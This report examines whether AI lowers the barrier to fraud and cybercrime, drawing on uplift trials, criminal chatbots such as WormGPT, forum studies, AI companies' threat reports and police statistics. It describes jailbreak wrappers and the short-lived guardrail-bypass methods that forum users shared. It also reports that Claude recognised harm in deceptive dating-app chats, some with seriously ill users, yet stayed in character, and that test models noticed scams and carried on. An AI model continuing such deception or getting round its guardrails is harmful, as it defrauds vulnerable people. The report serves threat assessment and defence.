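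### Narrowing the gap or multiplying skill

Researchers have two main hypotheses about who gains most from AI. The first is that AI helps novices catch up by supplying knowledge that experts already have. The second is that AI multiplies existing skill, because experts know what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer. AI would mostly add new criminals under the first hypothesis and mostly make existing ones more productive under the second.

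The choice of measure can determine which hypothesis seems right. Suppose AI raised novices' success rate from 2% to 20% and experts' from 40% to 60%. Novices' rate would have grown tenfold and experts' by only half, but experts would have gained more percentage points (20 versus 18). Task difficulty matters too. In the RAND trial, no gain could be measured for anyone on the harder chains, and technical participants may have gained little on the easiest chain because many could finish it unaided.

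*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. The study gave 24 novices and 24 experts two exercises in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Each participant had AI for one exercise, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. Experts gained little, and false suggestions sometimes made them worse at finding security flaws.

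These "novices" had experience with AI and reverse engineering, and many participants were students who had taken relevant courses. The novices were closer to generalists than to ordinary users. The AI assistants were models from 2024 and 2025, so the study may underestimate what both groups could do now.

The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. One member of each pair had a coding agent and the other had no AI. After eight hours, the average score was 66 with the agent and 27 without it, and the person with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The extra AI use cost about $7.50 per participant, or 5% of the $150 each was paid.

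The scores fit the narrowing hypothesis. The median was 13 without AI and 56.5 with it, while the highest score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. However, Yu and colleagues did not report results by skill level, and the group probably included few complete beginners, since all 40 participants broke into the outer part of the practice network.

Other results from the same trial favour the multiplying hypothesis. Working alone, the agent scored 76, above the average for people using it, but never reached the internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent did, compared with three of the 20 without. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually got in. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. A third noticed from experience that an attack was taking too long, which led the agent to find and fix the problem.

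Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly helped criminals who were already skilled. Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) quotes a forum post telling beginners to "first learn the ropes of programming". Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, reports that newcomers can lack the knowledge to check AI's output. Its competition data are mixed, though. Teams using AI had the largest advantage, 3.89 times, on medium-difficulty tasks, and a smaller one of 1.69 times among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

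Both hypotheses can be right about different kinds of work. AI seems to narrow the skill gap on short tasks with a clear goal, such as explaining a program, but skill still helps on long tasks that require deciding what to try next and when to give up. Holding one scam conversation is more like a short task, while running a fraud for months, with accounts closing and payments failing, is more like a long one. Better agents will probably make more of the decisions in long tasks themselves, as the RAND retest suggests.

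### A safe trial of novices and fraud

Existing fraud experiments do not measure how much AI helps novices. Gressel and colleagues compared an AI agent with human operators, but did not test whether AI made those operators better. Mai and colleagues tested the advice that models give and found that it barely changed with the criminal's stated skill, so any difference in results would have to come from how people used it. They recommend that future evaluations include human performance comparisons.

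A trial could fill this gap without teaching anyone to commit fraud. Participants would run an honest appeal for a fictional club inside a closed simulation and try to persuade simulated strangers to donate tokens. Some steps would be much the same as in a fraud, but participants would not practise deception or use real accounts. The table shows one possible design.

| Step in a fraud | Stand-in in the trial | What it would measure |
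|---|---|---|
| Finding targets and making contact | A simulated social network that sometimes closes accounts | Whether people can start, and recover from setbacks |
| Holding the conversation | Simulated strangers, all played by one fixed model | Share of strangers who donate |
| Taking payment | A simulated payment page that sometimes fails | Share of promised donations that arrive |
| Fake identities and cashing out | None, for safety | Nothing, so estimates would have to come from police and banks |

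The researchers would recruit ordinary users, generalists and specialists, and give each person the same budget and one week. They would randomly assign people to work with only the internet, with a chatbot, or with a ready-made agent. They would also run the agent alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, to see whether the people add anything. They would record each step separately, because step-by-step success rates are now scarce. They would use one model to play every stranger, to avoid the problem in Squire's test, where each model played both sides.

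The trial would need far more people than RAND's. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% with 95% power would take about 220 ordinary users in each group, or 660 across the three groups, not counting generalists or specialists. Supervised computers would help stop people in the internet-only group from using AI, and the researchers would have to keep the same model versions throughout.

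The main weakness is that results on an honest task may not predict results on a dishonest one. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings about harmless work do not readily apply to malicious work, partly because safety depends on what the most determined people can do, not the average person. An honest appeal would also trigger few refusals, so the trial would overstate the help a fraudster gets from closed models. Researchers could check whether results on the honest task predict results on scams by running many models, without human participants, on both the club appeal and existing scam simulations. If the models that did well on one also did well on the other, the appeal would be a more credible substitute.

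A second check would compare the simulated strangers with a small number of real volunteers. Gressel and colleagues screened people for severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and set rules for stopping a conversation, and these safeguards would be a good starting point.

Any such trial would take months, and RAND's experience suggests that newer models could make the results outdated before publication. Researchers could cheaply rerun the agent alone on each major new model and repeat the human trial when the agent's results improved sharply. AI developers already treat help for novices as a warning sign in their safety policies, so they have a reason to pay for this work.

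## Criminal AI products, and what forum users say of them

Controlled trials measure what novices can do when researchers choose the tools and the task, while advertisements and discussions on criminal forums are evidence of what people who want to commit crimes have bought and whether it helped them. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, and the earliest paid AI service it found dates from 12 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT.

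By October 2023 they had found 14 paid services from 11 sellers and 198 free projects on two ordinary websites that host chatbots, for a total of 212. Nearly all of them offered to write malicious code, and fewer offered phishing emails or fake websites. The packaging lag was short because the sellers had usually added little of their own. Some put a web page in front of a commercial model, with hidden instructions meant to weaken its guardrails, while others used a model that had no guardrails.

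### WormGPT and the products of 2023

The best-known product, WormGPT, went on sale in mid-2023 for €60 a month or €550 a year, according to Tech Newsday's *Anonymous hacker launches WormGPT* (2023). Its developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, built it on GPT-J, an open model that was already old. Krebs on Security's *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service ‘WormGPT’* (2023) reported on 8 August that he was adding restrictions because customers were trying to create ransomware and phishing scams. He closed the service that day, after more than a hundred news outlets had covered it, according to the security company SOCRadar. A day later another seller was advertising a replacement, Evil-GPT, for $10.

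Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses. The total is about half of what all the malware listings on eight earlier markets earned in six years, but 84 payments imply at most about 84 customers. Payments kept arriving for five weeks after WormGPT closed. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing, so some of the revenue probably came from people who got nothing.

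They obtained nine of the 14 services and asked each for phishing emails 15 times. The table shows how often the emails were readable and got past a spam filter.

| Product | Price in 2023 | Usable phishing emails | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €60 to €109 a month | Never delivered | Closed in August 2023 |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Never delivered | Advertisement gone by March 2024 |
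| WolfGPT | $150 | 67% | Stopped working in January 2024 |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 27% | Stopped working in January 2024 |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 0% | Offline by March 2024 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 0% | Still working in March 2024 |

Price was a poor guide to quality, as BadGPT cost twelve times as much as Evil-GPT and did worse. In a test, 83 volunteers recognised 78% of the emails from these products as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails. The volunteers were generally suspicious, and also flagged more than a third of the genuine emails. Current models write far better than those of 2023, so these results are weak evidence of the quality of such products today.

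Only four of the nine services still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on, and two had lost their websites. But 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements overestimates the number of working products.

### Later chatbots

Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* describes two later versions, one running on Grok and the other on a model from the French company Mistral. The more recent WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and a rival, KawaiiGPT, was free, according to CyberInsider's *Malicious AI tools can generate ransomware payloads on the fly*. Researchers at Unit 42 found that WormGPT 4 could write working ransomware and convincing phishing emails. A buyer would still have to break into a network to use the ransomware.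 The monthly price had hardly changed since 2023, while quality had clearly improved.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, the security company Trend Micro tested a rival product with questions a typical cybercriminal might ask, and advised defenders to "watch, not fear" such tools. ReliaQuest, another security company, says so many sellers offer access to existing models because building an effective criminal tool is expensive and hard, and the result is unreliable.

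Forum users have also become wary of criminal AI products. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 discussions from January to July 2025 and counted 27 such products, only six of which came up more than twice. Users dismissed several as scams or renamed mainstream chatbots. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found only 32 relevant listings among 16,106 on three forums. Most promoted products like WormGPT. The rest were mainly instructions from skilled users for running an uncensored model at home, which an ordinary user would struggle to follow.

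### Resold accounts and paid help

Many criminals prefer the mainstream models, and a trade in accounts has grown to supply them. In June 2025 one seller offered accounts with Google's most expensive AI subscription, then $250 a month, for $80 each. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users often reached their usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts. Such an account saves money and may hide the buyer's identity, but it doesn't make the buyer more skilled, and the provider can still refuse requests or close the account. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have also seen more sellers taking payment for Claude access they don't have.

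Dupont and colleagues found that some developers offered to install and host models for people without the hardware or knowledge. One forum user was willing to pay $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model for hacking questions. This is a single post, but it suggests that some people would pay much more for help setting up a criminal tool than the $70 or so that people in China were paying for an installer to visit and set up an ordinary agent.

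The closest thing to a packaged fraud agent in these discussions was an automated caller that a seller advertised on a vetted forum in May 2025. According to the advertisement, the software would phone victims, converse with them in several languages, and obtain a security code or pass them to a human scammer. The seller configured it for each customer, so the product still required a specialist, though the buyer did not have to be one. A month later, another user of the forum warned that the seller of a calling tool could secretly collect the stolen details while the buyer did the work. Nobody in either exchange provided evidence of how well the callers performed.

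### Face-swapping and voice cloning

Face-swapping software replaces a person's face on a video call with another, and voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's voice. Both could help a fraudster pass as a romantic partner or a company executive. Hughes and colleagues found many discussions of these techniques, but users discussing fraud against businesses were mostly commenting on news stories. They suspect that only more professional groups use the techniques to defraud businesses.

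Users had more practical experience with romance scams and with getting fake accounts through identity checks. In early 2025 one user described starting a business with face-swapped content and expanding it as the money came in. He had bought a computer and software, and now answered messages with a cloned voice. He used live face-swapping only in "very specific cases", when somebody insisted on a video call. Nobody verified his story, and he was not a beginner, but voice messages are plausibly easier to fake than live video.

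Counts of forum posts also suggest limited use. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They found 242 mentions of deepfakes, voice cloning and similar tools, and 109 of WormGPT and its imitators.

### How Hughes and colleagues studied the forums

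The largest study of what criminals say about AI is by Hughes and colleagues. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", then removed threads that began before November 2022. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Words like "model" also match unrelated conversations, so probably far fewer of the threads were about AI.

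The researchers could not read every thread, so they used software to sort them into 122 topics and read a selection closely. Eleven of the topics concerned AI, and none of these had more than 100 threads in any month. For close reading, the researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, another 300 across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as discussions of AI-assisted coding. Two of them analysed these 3,203 threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

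About 80% of the language model's picks were relevant, but it nearly always mislabelled their subject, including whether a user had overcome a barrier with AI. Relying on its picks alone would also have suggested that forum users mostly talked about coding. The random sample corrected this but could miss rare events. If 1% of threads had described a novice succeeding with AI, the 300 random threads would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% had, the chance would have been 26%. The researchers' additional reading makes it unlikely that they missed anything common.

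### Why AI did little for beginners

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had lowered the barrier to entry by the end of 2025. The main reason is that a lack of coding skill seldom kept people out. Criminal services had removed much of the technical work before AI, so beginners could already buy or download scripts, templates and complete methods. A tested, ready-made script is more useful to a novice than new code from a chatbot, which may contain errors the novice can't find.

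Experienced programmers gained more from AI than beginners did. They could break a project into small tasks and spot wrong answers. They mostly used AI for ordinary software, in place of web searches. Beginners went to forums for company as well as instruction. Many enjoyed talking about unrestricted chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to build working tools with them.

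AI had made a larger difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as websites full of advertisements, social media bots and some romance scams, though people still had to edit the text and manage the accounts. Some romance scammers complained that AI was hurting their business, because lonely people now talked to chatbots instead and targets had become more suspicious. A few users recommended going back to personal conversations with fewer people.

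Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar division on Dread. Only 0.30% of the posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of these mentions were in the hacking community. The community for attacks on banks had three mentions, and the one for money laundering had five. The counts cover eight years, nearly five of them before ChatGPT, so the average understates recent interest. They would also miss someone who uses AI every day to write messages but never mentions it. The data end in January 2026, before ready-made agents became popular.

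Hughes and colleagues' explanation weakens the difficulty argument. If coding was never the main obstacle to crime, the poor results of coding assistants are weak evidence about tools that take over conversation and administration, which occupy most of the workers in a scam.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with roughly 2,600 a month before. Growing interest in AI probably accounts for some of the increase, but changes in what the researchers collected could also have contributed.

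From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it to write ordinary business software. They also began to request and advertise ready-made skills for agents. Some discussed using agents, usually for dull maintenance and for running bots. Users also talked more about phone farms, which are banks of handsets that make automated accounts look like separate people.

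Many beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools, and others had accumulated code they didn't understand and could not repair. Users also commonly announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it. Freelance programmers reported falling prices. AI had evidently made it easier for some people to produce software, but they still had trouble selling it.

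This update is weaker evidence than the original study. A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and that method had earlier exaggerated the amount of talk about coding. The forum complaints also contrast with the RAND retest, in which an agent needed almost no expert guidance. But forum users have to choose their own goals and find someone to pay them, and some may have been using cheaper models.

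### What guardrails cost criminals

In 2023, forum users readily shared ways of getting mainstream chatbots to ignore their guardrails. By late 2024 many were frustrated because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week, according to Hughes and colleagues. Some users turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method that works keeps working, but these models were slower and much less capable. Dupont and colleagues found the same complaint in discussions from 2025.

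Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails help even when individuals can get round them. A fraudster who loses access every week can still write a few messages, but will find it difficult to build a large automated operation on a tool that keeps failing. Monitoring is another obstacle. Forum users told one another that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and advised removing every identifying detail from a conversation.

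Prices might eventually provide a better measure than complaints. In 2023 a group on one forum charged $1 per picture for sexualised images of real people, which mainstream image generators would not make. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a service can charge only while guardrails keep most people from making the images themselves, so its price over time could indicate how well the guardrails work. Nobody seems to have tracked the prices of fraud tools in this way.

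The forum evidence on guardrails warrants caution, partly because people who find a reliable way around them have good reason not to publish it, so complaints are likely to be overrepresented. Open-weight models have also improved. In Squire's marketplace test, closed models took money less often than open-weight ones. Some open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but a fraudster no longer needs the best closed model to hold a short conversation. Guardrails on closed models therefore probably slow fraud less than they did in 2024, and less than they slow advanced hacking.

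### A gang in a box, or a slightly lower barrier

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures as extremes for comparison, not as forecasts. In one, the "stand-alone complex", a criminal can buy a gang in a box, a set of agents that run most of an operation by themselves and earn their owner an income. Individuals could run crimes that now require an organisation, though people would still do some of the work because the tools would be unreliable and the police and technology companies would keep responding.

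The milder future is called "vibercrime", after "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests). Skilled criminals would become somewhat more productive, and the barrier to entry would fall far enough to let in more beginners, who would sell poor products they cannot maintain. The structure of the criminal economy would stay much the same.

| Sign | Which future it would fit | Evidence from forums to July 2026 |
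|---|---|---|
| Sellers offer agents that run a whole crime | Gang in a box | None found on open forums; automated callers on a vetted forum in 2025 |
| Agents take over administration | Gang in a box | Very little until 2025; some routine tasks in 2026 |
| Coding assistants become normal | Vibercrime | Yes, from January 2026 |
| Newcomers flood the market with weak products | Vibercrime | Partly: many finished projects, few sales |
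| Beginners succeed without expert help | Both | Little evidence, and many complaints |

By July 2026 the evidence was closer to the vibercrime scenario, although even that assumes the barrier for beginners has fallen further than Hughes and colleagues observed. The signs of a gang in a box are mostly in areas that criminals had already automated, such as running large numbers of social media accounts. The researchers advised governments and companies "don't panic", but added that criminal markets for agents might develop once legitimate businesses had learned to automate whole jobs.

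### People who do not post

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations may behave differently. Workers in romance-scam compounds, for example, told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily, but hardly any of that activity was visible on the forums, where an organisation that trains its own staff has no need to seek advice.

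Successful individuals also have reasons to stay quiet. One forum user wrote in 2023 that the few who do well "would never want to attract any attention" to their work. Hughes and colleagues argue, however, that useful techniques rarely stay secret. If AI were transforming crime, they would expect people to be selling tools and guides on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques.

Their reply is convincing for products aimed at ordinary users, because sellers have to advertise where inexperienced buyers will see them. It is much less convincing for skilled groups, which can profit from a private tool for years without selling it. A few such groups with good agents could defraud a great many people and leave almost no trace on open forums.

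Dupont and colleagues partly fill the gap, since their sample includes forums that vet their members. They found more ambitious projects there but still judged criminal use of AI to be at an experimental stage. However, their data end in July 2025, and they warn that members may withhold their most valuable knowledge. Some posts may also come from undercover security analysts.

Much of the trade may have moved off the forums. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities on Telegram and found that about 19% advertised infrastructure, such as hosting from providers that ignore complaints. One group posted more than half of these advertisements. The study did not look for AI products, but it found a busy market outside the forums. A seller with a working AI agent that lets ordinary users commit fraud might well advertise there first, and researchers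 who only read forums would learn of it late.

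## Fraud cases reported by AI companies and the police

Many groups that stay off criminal forums still use commercial AI models, and the companies that run those models can read what the groups type. Since August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have described several frauds in some detail. Police figures come from victims, who see a different part of the same crimes.

### A writing assistant for romance scammers

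Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped people write to romance-scam targets. It offered several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning emotionally intelligent. Users could ask for replies suited to each stage of a scam, improve their profile pictures, and write to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

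The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic gives no figure for victims or losses. Some users may have just been curious. Even if only one in ten was an active scammer, though, the bot would have had about 1,000 of them, compared with at most about 84 paying customers for WormGPT in 2023.

Building the bot required connecting a messaging service to several models, which a generalist could do. Using it only required knowing how to send a message. The users still found the targets, chose what to send and collected the money, so this was AI-assisted fraud. Since the service operated mainly in Chinese and its targets were abroad, AI mostly replaced language ability.

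### Two operations in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes in more detail the partly automated fake dating agency mentioned earlier. The operation very likely worked from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Its social media advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the target wanted to meet, and sent him to Telegram.

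There, workers using ChatGPT and automated messages continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed the target to pay for a series of tasks, and the scammers finally invented fees to extract one last large sum. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, apparently by mistake). Once a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him.

Staff worked in departments for lead generation, reception and supervision. They asked ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's models and how to update their website, so at least one of them was probably a generalist using AI to fill gaps. The people who chatted with targets could be ordinary users. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim.

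OpenAI thought the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The second operation, also very likely Cambodian, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. It posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, offered to recover the money, and then asked for fees in advance. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make them sound like an American lawyer's, but also to make fake professional documents, such as a New York bar membership card. People ran every step, and AI replaced language ability and some knowledge of how lawyers write. Based on the messages, individual victims seem to have lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this either.

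OpenAI doubts that AI-written content determined how successful these operations were. The dating agency seems to have reached most of its victims through targeted advertising, which requires money more than technical skill.

### A dating network with 4,700 AI personas

Anthropic described the most automated case in September 2026. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude wrote the messages for most of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The users, who were in the United States, had to buy in-app coins to keep matching and chatting.

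That is about 170,000 messages a day. Assuming one person could send a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours, and so send 1,440, the studio would have needed about 117 people a day without Claude, or nearly 60 on each of two shifts.

The studio still recruited gig workers for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. It mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at about one real profile for every three AI profiles. If that ratio held across the whole network, the network included roughly 1,600 real people. A weaker model from another company suggested replies, and the workers chose one with a tap.

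The studio's developers were specialists who built and maintained the apps, combined models from several companies, and designed the apps to hide some features from app store reviewers. The gig workers needed almost no skill. Because the studio charged for messages, nobody had to talk a victim into a bank transfer either. Anthropic does not say how much the studio earned.

Claude's safeguards did little in this case. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Some models in Squire's marketplace test also noticed a scam and carried on.

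### Operators who seemed to lack the skill

In the cases so far, AI mainly replaced labour or language skills. In a 2025 report, Anthropic claimed that AI had also replaced technical skill for North Koreans who use false identities to get remote programming jobs and so raise money for their government's weapons programmes. Earlier operators had trained for years at elite universities. Anthropic concluded that the new ones could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs.

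If that is right, AI replaced years of training. But Anthropic can see only what people ask for, not what they could do without AI, and competent programmers also ask AI for help with simple tasks. A state scheme with long experience of placing people in foreign companies also supported the workers.

The same report describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude. Anthropic gives no sales figures. By contrast, the Spanish-speaking owner of an invite-only shop for stolen card details was technically skilled and used a coding agent for work that would normally have taken a team of developers. Anthropic also mentions a service that sold synthetic identities, but it describes the service's methods by repeating the text about the card shop, so the case provides little evidence.

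The table classifies the main cases. The levels of skill are judgements based on the companies' descriptions.

| Case | Reported size | Automation | Who set it up | Who worked with it | What AI mainly replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram romance bot | Over 10,000 monthly users | Assisted | Generalist | Ordinary users | Language ability |
| Fake dating agency | Hundreds of targets at a time, unverified | Partly automated | Generalist | Ordinary users in an organisation | Labour and language ability |
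| Fake law firms | At least six firms | Assisted | Probably generalists | Ordinary users | Language ability |
| Dating apps | 25,000 people in two weeks | Conversation mostly automated | Specialists | Gig workers | Labour |
| North Korean workers | A large number of accounts | Assisted | State scheme | Ordinary users or weak generalists | Skill |
| Stolen-card shop | Not given | Assisted | Specialist | The same specialist | Programmers' labour |

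None of these cases involves an ordinary user working alone who had an agent carry out a complete fraud. Where ordinary users took part, someone more capable had built the tool or was running the organisation.

### British reports that name AI

British fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from a very small number, 193 in 2024–25, to 956 in 2025–26, according to the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally. That is a rise of 395%. RUSI gives the rise as 370%, citing the annual assessment that the force was announcing when it published those counts. A difference of about ten reports in the 2024–25 count could explain the gap.

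Reported losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss per report rose from about £6,200 to £10,000. Both totals are small compared with fraud as a whole. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* implies that victims lost as much to investment fraud in four days, on average, as they lost to AI-enabled fraud in the whole year. The force received 34,673 reports of investment fraud in 2025, and its *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* adds 10,784 reports of romance fraud. Even if all 956 AI reports concerned these two crimes, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

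Changes in reporting explain part of the rise. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025, partway through the second year. The City of London Police presented the new service as quicker, clearer and more supportive, which may have encouraged more people to come forward. Police also attribute some of the 29% increase in romance fraud reports to greater awareness and confidence in reporting. But if AI reports had grown at that rate, they would have reached about 250 in 2025–26, not 956. Most of the rise must come from more use of AI, more victims noticing it, or a change in how the service records it. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

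Victims also notice some kinds of AI much more than others. Investment fraud made up the largest share of the AI reports, and victims commonly described fake videos of public figures endorsing an investment. Someone who receives a well-translated message, or chats with a machine for a month, may never suspect that AI was involved. The count therefore probably misses most of the uses that AI companies describe, and it does not measure how often fraudsters use agents.

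The National Assessment Centre (2026), which assesses serious crime in Britain, also uses intelligence that does not depend on victims' reports. It judges that fraud has probably increased since 2023, and that criminals are lowering barriers to entry with ready-made fraud products and generative AI. It considers both organised groups and individual criminals part of the threat.

### Where INTERPOL's figure of 4.5 comes from

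In a March 2026 press release, INTERPOL said that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but the full report, INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), calls the figure an estimate. The figure comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its data to police forces and banks.

Jacqueline Burns Koven explained the figure to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The company compared cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with those that had not. The first group took an average of $3.2 million per scam and the second $719,000, a ratio of about 4.5.

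These figures are revenues, and the ratio of profits would be the same only if both groups spent an equal share of their revenue on staff, tools and laundering. Chainalysis did not measure costs. The figures also cover only cryptocurrency scams, while INTERPOL's wording covers fraud in general.

Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see, so the comparison group also includes scams that bought AI tools. If AI does raise revenue, including them would make the 4.5 ratio too low.

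A more serious bias probably makes it too high. Large, well-organised scams are more likely to buy tools of every kind, so they would earn more even if the AI did nothing. In the same testimony, scams that bought phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A phishing kit can't plausibly multiply a scam's income by 688. Mostly bigger operations buy these things, and the same is probably true of AI tools.

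According to the testimony, scams linked to AI sellers had median revenue of $4,838 a day, against $518 for other scams, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, against 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high for the AI-linked scams, which suggests that they collected more payments rather than larger ones. This inference is rough because it compares a median with an average, but it is consistent with AI, or a bigger staff, letting scammers handle more victims at once. Burns Koven attributes more to AI, and takes the figures as a sign that it also makes the larger scams more persuasive.

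INTERPOL's claim that AI agents can run entire fraud schemes also has a narrower basis. The full assessment refers to Anthropic's 2025 report, and its description matches a case in which one hacker used a coding agent to steal data from organisations and demand ransoms. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The agent chose which data to take and helped set the ransoms, while the hacker supplied preferred methods and a cover story. The case is good evidence that agents can do much of the work of extortion by hacking, but weak evidence about romance or investment scams, because it involved no long deception of a victim.

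### What AI companies cannot see

An AI company sees only the accounts on its own service. The dating-app studio used Anthropic's model for conversation, a second company's for suggested replies and a third's for pictures, so Anthropic could directly observe only the first use. People who run open-weight models on their own machines do not appear in any company's records. Company records also omit most of what happens after a conversation, so OpenAI had to estimate the dating agency's income from what the scammers typed.

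The operators that companies catch are probably also more careless than average. One user in the Cambodian dating scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. A more cautious group might split its work across accounts so that no single account looked suspicious.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic favoured notable and novel ones. This probably makes automation look more advanced than it usually is. Companies may also benefit from publishing cases that make them look vigilant or their models look powerful.

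The case reports also don't give the share of all frauds that they cover. A company that publishes ten cases may have detected 20 frauds or 20,000, and either way the number it missed is unknown. Published cases might rise only because a company hired more investigators. The reports are therefore strong evidence that a kind of fraud is possible, since somebody has done it, but very weak evidence of how common it is or how many novices have tried and failed.

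### Whether the cases contradict the forums

Hughes and colleagues found little sign on criminal forums that AI had made it easier for beginners to start. Most of the company cases fit that finding because they involve better organised groups. The Cambodian operations had departments and supervisors, the app studio employed developers, and the North Koreans worked for a state. INTERPOL also considers financial fraudsters highly organised, skilled and adaptable, but says low start-up costs attract people from many economic backgrounds.

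Both kinds of evidence also suggest that AI works well in schemes that depend on volume. Forum users reported the most success with these schemes, and the dating apps are an extreme example. In both cases, people still handled accounts, payments and anything that required a real face.

The ransomware seller is harder to reconcile with the forum findings, because the seller advertised on Dread, one of the forums researchers have searched. One apparent success doesn't contradict a finding about what usually happens, especially when nobody knows whether the customers were satisfied. But it means that some people with little skill had obtained working tools from AI by 2025.

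The Telegram bot matters more because it gave ordinary users a finished product, and its reported audience was far larger than that of any criminal chatbot found on the forums. Researchers could easily have missed it, because it was a Chinese-language service on a messaging app. Burns Koven describes a large Chinese-language trade in which marketplaces hold buyers' money in escrow while vendors sell AI software, lists of potential victims and social media accounts. One of the largest marketplaces, Huione Guarantee, effectively shut down after the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system, but many of its vendors moved elsewhere. INTERPOL reports that criminal marketplaces also offer AI chatbots for winning victims' trust, alongside fake trading platforms and money laundering.

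Forum studies may therefore underestimate how far sellers have turned the conversation stage of a fraud into a ready-made product, especially for Chinese-speaking buyers. Neither Burns Koven nor INTERPOL says how well the chatbots work, or how many buyers are individuals new to fraud rather than scam centres adding to their existing tools.

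## Obstacles other than skill: accounts, payments and victims

An ordinary user with a chatbot that could win anybody's trust would still need accounts that platforms had not closed, a way to receive the money, and people willing to pay. Accounts are cheap to buy, but the other two are harder to get, and competition among fraudsters may make them scarcer.

### Accounts and phone numbers

Most platforms text a code to an applicant's phone number before opening an account. Sellers get round this check with SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards and receive codes for customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to pass the check on more than 500 platforms, based on four of the ten busiest sellers at any one time. In the year to July 2025, the average price per check was $0.10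 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply.

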